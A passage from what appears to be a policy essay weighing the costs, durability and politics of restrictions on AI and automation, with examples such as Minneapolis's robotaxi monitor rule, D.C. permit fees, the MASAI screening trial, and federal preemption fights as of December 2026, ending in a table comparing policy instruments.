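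Mandates also raise prices. In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council narrowly voted to require a licensed driver within reach of the controls of every driverless ride-hailing car, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. The rule was to take effect in October 2027 unless Mayor Jacob Frey, a critic of the rule, vetoed it. The driver would earn at least the minimum wage, about $16 an hour in Minneapolis. At that wage and two rides an hour, the driver would add about $8 to the cost of each ride. Waymo called the rule "a de facto ban", according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*.

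People with the fewest alternatives lose the most from rules like this. At a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, called driverless cars "a key to independence" for people who can't drive, some of whom face discrimination from ride-hailing drivers (Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026)). Likewise, a rule that only lawyers may give legal advice doesn't help people who will never have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

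Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A bill in Washington, D.C. would let a company operate driverless taxis if it paid $6 million for a three-year permit, tested for 250,000 miles, carried $5 million in insurance and started with no more than 200 cars, according to Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). Alphabet can afford these requirements more easily than a start-up can.

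Finally, a mandate can preserve a job after its purpose is gone, as when American railroads kept firemen, who had tended the boilers on steam engines, on diesel locomotives. A person who spends a shift watching a car drive itself earns a wage but decides nothing, and could have done useful work elsewhere.

### Replies

The efficiency case leaves out the value of influence, though people already accept inefficiency to keep it. A judge alone could decide criminal cases faster and more cheaply than a jury of twelve, but Americans keep juries partly so that the government can't imprison people without persuading some of their fellow citizens.

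This reply is a stronger argument for juries than for safety monitors, because a juror can refuse to convict. A monitor in Minneapolis would have no comparable decision to make and would be as easy to replace in a strike as an untrained truck attendant.

Part of the cost of restrictions also pays for resilience when technology fails. When a power failure knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Human drivers mostly treated the signals as stop signs and kept going. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, in case GPS failed. This kind of resilience requires people who practice the work, which is a reason to keep some human drivers rather than put a passive monitor in every car.

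The most persuasive reply to concerns about cost is that a mandate can be cheap if it covers only a few important decisions. The United States has about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks. If each costs about $75,000 a year with benefits, keeping them all on the job after trucks could drive themselves would cost $165 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of national output. American employers lay off or fire about 20 million people a year. Requiring a manager to spend two hours on each case, at $50 an hour, would cost $2 billion a year, about one eightieth as much, and would apply to a decision that matters a great deal to the worker.

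Legislators can also choose how much human work to require. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the mammograms so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers than when two of them read every scan, according to results published in 2025. A law requiring one radiologist per scan would have added no work, while requiring two would have added nearly 80 percent more and, on this evidence, led to fewer cancers being found.

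Washington's bill and Minneapolis's ordinance show the trade-off between cost and influence. Washington's permit would cost $10,000 per car per year if a company runs the full 200 cars. For a car that drives 50,000 miles a year, that is 20 cents a mile, and the bill adds a tax of 15 cents a mile. Together they would add about $1.75 to a five-mile ride, compared with $8 for the monitor in Minneapolis's ordinance. Unions opposed Washington's bill even though part of the money would retrain drivers, who would still lose their jobs and with them any power to stop work.

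### How much an abstaining country gives up

The cost of abstaining from AI depends mostly on how much AI adds to growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and each would grow 2 percent a year without AI. One uses AI freely and the other abstains. The table shows how large the first country's economy would be after 20 years, as a multiple of the other's.

| Growth with AI | The other country gives up all the extra growth | The other country gives up a tenth of it |
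|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.22 times | 1.02 times |
| 10% a year | 4.5 times | 1.16 times |

The abstaining country's economy would still grow by almost half in that time, so its people could live better than before. Its security would be harder to maintain. If the faster-growing country spent 2 percent of its output on defense, a complete abstainer would have to spend 2.4 percent of its own output to match that spending in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

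Most economists' forecasts are closer to the first case, or below it. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. OECD economists expected it to add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. The second case has supporters too. Dario Amodei has suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought growth above 30 percent a year was plausible if AI could replace most human labor, but said nobody should be highly confident of it. China grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades while catching up with richer countries, but no country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for that long.

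One of the industry's own estimates implies that present rules cost little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, calculated that overriding state AI laws would speed up AI adoption enough to bring the federal government $561 billion in extra taxes through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The $561 billion is roughly 1 percent of what the government will collect over that period, and it depends on the association's own assumptions.

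Restrictions are therefore affordable now, but they would become much more expensive if the optimists about growth are right. AI would also be replacing the most people then, so the pressure to drop the rules would be strongest when people most needed them.

### Competitive survival

A firm's ability to compete depends mostly on its costs. A firm that keeps people doing work its rivals have automated must charge more or earn less. But a law that binds every seller in a market raises costs for all of them, so a mandate can be safer for a firm than a voluntary promise, such as the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped.

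No government can impose restrictions on every country. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that people can choose less competitive technologies for a while, but military and economic competition limits their choices in the long run. Japan's shoguns restricted foreign contact from the 1630s, and the country fell far behind in weapons. They could keep this policy until American warships arrived in 1853.

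Morgan MacInnes and co-authors applied this reasoning in 2024 to the way states treat their people. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, a technology that looks beneficial can reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive, because "what is effective becomes mandatory". Competition between states sometimes helped ordinary people in the past, since states that needed mass armies had reasons to offer schooling and votes. If armies and offices no longer needed people, governments that spent little on their people could gain the advantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries with the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had lost the most influence.

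The pressure to compete varies with the international situation. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) found in two centuries of data that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. An agreement that made governments feel safer could therefore make restrictions on AI easier to keep, even if it didn't mention jobs.

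What a country loses by restricting AI also depends on which activity it restricts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony* describes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that national power depends less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy over decades. If he is right, slowing the leading AI companies would weaken a country less than broadly limiting how its hospitals, factories and offices use AI. Reserving a few decisions for people would do little harm in either case.

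### Conditions under which restrictions last

Restrictions last most easily on local services, such as New Jersey's gas stations. Government work is also protected from competition, since an applicant for a Danish pension can't take her claim to another country's welfare office.

Border adjustments extend this protection to traded goods. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers of steel, cement and some other products for the carbon that foreign producers emitted, so that European producers who pay for carbon at home aren't undercut. A similar charge on work done by AI would be harder to run, because a customs officer can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an insurance policy. A tax collected where the customer lives, like the proposed token tax, avoids this problem by charging domestic and foreign providers the same.

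Shared standards help if somebody enforces them evenly. International rules require large ships to carry a certificate stating the minimum crew, and ports can detain a ship that sails with fewer people. But the country where the ship is registered sets that minimum, and owners can register almost anywhere, so a country can attract ships by accepting small crews. Delaware has a similar reason to welcome companies run by AI.

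Treaties hold better when staying out is costly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and eventually every country did. An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries outside it, but this would work only while a few friendly countries controlled the supply.

A large market such as the EU can impose its rules on foreign companies without a treaty, because few of them will give up 450 million customers. Some companies apply European rules everywhere because making one version of a product costs less than making two. Requirements for human review spread less readily because a company can limit the review to its European customers, as British lenders can.

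### Whether regulation drives business away

Companies often warn that regulation will make them leave. Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, told a December 2026 panel that conflicting rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Companies sometimes do leave over local rules. Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas in 2016 after voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and returned the next year when the state overrode the rule. In 2024 both companies threatened to leave Minneapolis over a minimum pay rate for drivers, but stayed after the state legislature replaced the city's rate with a lower one. In both disputes the companies got most of what they wanted by persuading the state to overrule the city.

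Restrictions often have small effects when companies can't move without losing their customers. Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared neighboring American counties on opposite sides of state borders and found no detectable loss of restaurant jobs where the minimum wage was higher. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on environmental rules and found only small effects on trade and where factories are located.

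Regulation seems to hurt newcomers more than established companies. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Other researchers found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies after the law took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining use grew.

None of these rules stopped firms from using a technology that was many times cheaper, so firms may react more strongly to strict limits on AI than they did to these rules. The evidence still suggests exempting small firms where possible.

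### Politics in December 2026

American states have passed most of the country's laws on human decisions, and the federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. An executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. By May 2026, several of the steps it required had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

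The pressure may have had an effect anyway. Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

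Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and it has mostly refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, and one clause directly threatens mandates for human involvement. It says states should not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026)). An employer can lawfully fire someone without AI, so it could argue that California's extra step for firings based on software is such a burden. A state could avoid this argument by requiring a manager to review the file before every dismissal, whatever tools the employer used.

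The main House bill is much less threatening to such laws. A June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI but let states regulate its use (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers of very large models and doesn't affect state rules for businesses that use them. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping stricter state laws in force as well. Democrats will control both houses from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)), so a broad override looks unlikely before 2029. Trump can also veto any bill he considers too strict.

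Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord concerns how companies control their systems, so a company could honor every promise while replacing its whole staff with AI.

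After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. The announcements didn't include limits on what either country may automate. The talks may still help indirectly by making leaders feel less threatened, if Milner and Solstad are right that leaders adopt technology faster when they feel threatened. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

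The public favors restrictions more than most governments do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Neither poll tested whether people would pay higher prices, such as $8 more for a taxi.

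Organized workers have done best where the law already forbids a technology and they only need to block a change. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the governor's office dropped a provision legalizing driverless taxis after a union of app drivers objected. *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (Teamsters Local 639, 2026) claims that such bills had failed that year in every state that considered one. In California and Texas, where driverless vehicles are already legal, unions need a new law to restrict them, and California's governor vetoed theirs twice. Restrictions are therefore easier to keep than to win, which is a reason to adopt them before firms depend on the technology.

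### The instruments compared

These ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far. "High" under evasion means the rule is hard to evade, and "high" under cost means it is expensive.

| Instrument | Influence protected | Resistance to evasion | Cost | Competitive survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for humans | High: officials can refuse unlawful orders | Low: a person can copy the machine's answer | Low, if the law reserves few decisions | High for courts and public offices, low for weapons |
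| Rights to human review | Low: they usually change one case at a time | Medium: firms must answer, but few people ask | Low: few people use them | High: foreign sellers often have to comply too |
| Disclosure and impact assessments | Low, unless readers have some other power to act | Low: organizations describe themselves | Low: mostly paperwork | High: firms keep using the software |
| Limits on AI-run companies | Medium: owners keep control, workers gain nothing | Low: an owner can sign whatever the AI proposes | Medium: decisions take longer | Low: owners can register elsewhere |
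| Labor agreements | High: workers bargain over the pace and terms of change | Medium: arbitrators enforce them, but new firms needn't sign | Medium: customers pay more | Medium: strong at ports, weak where start-ups can enter |
| Required staffing, such as a driver in each truck | Medium: depends on how hard the workers are to replace | High: an empty seat is easy to see | High: employers pay for the person and the machine | Medium: works for local services until a higher government overrules it |
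| Automation and token taxes | Medium, if they keep people in work; otherwise low | Medium: firms can run open models or relabel purchases | Medium: some useful automation stops | Medium: better when the tax follows the customer |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Low: most plans give income without votes | Medium: governments can raid funds | Low: it mostly moves wealth | Medium: founders may start their next company abroad |
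| Competition policy | Medium: customers and governments can switch suppliers | Medium: licensing deals avoid merger review | Low: it tends to lower prices | High: cheaper AI helps other firms |
| Public and cooperative AI | Medium: governments gain bargaining power, citizens rarely get a binding say | Medium: a government can slant the system or stop paying for it | Medium: it needs steady public money | Medium: good enough for offices, behind in cybersecurity |
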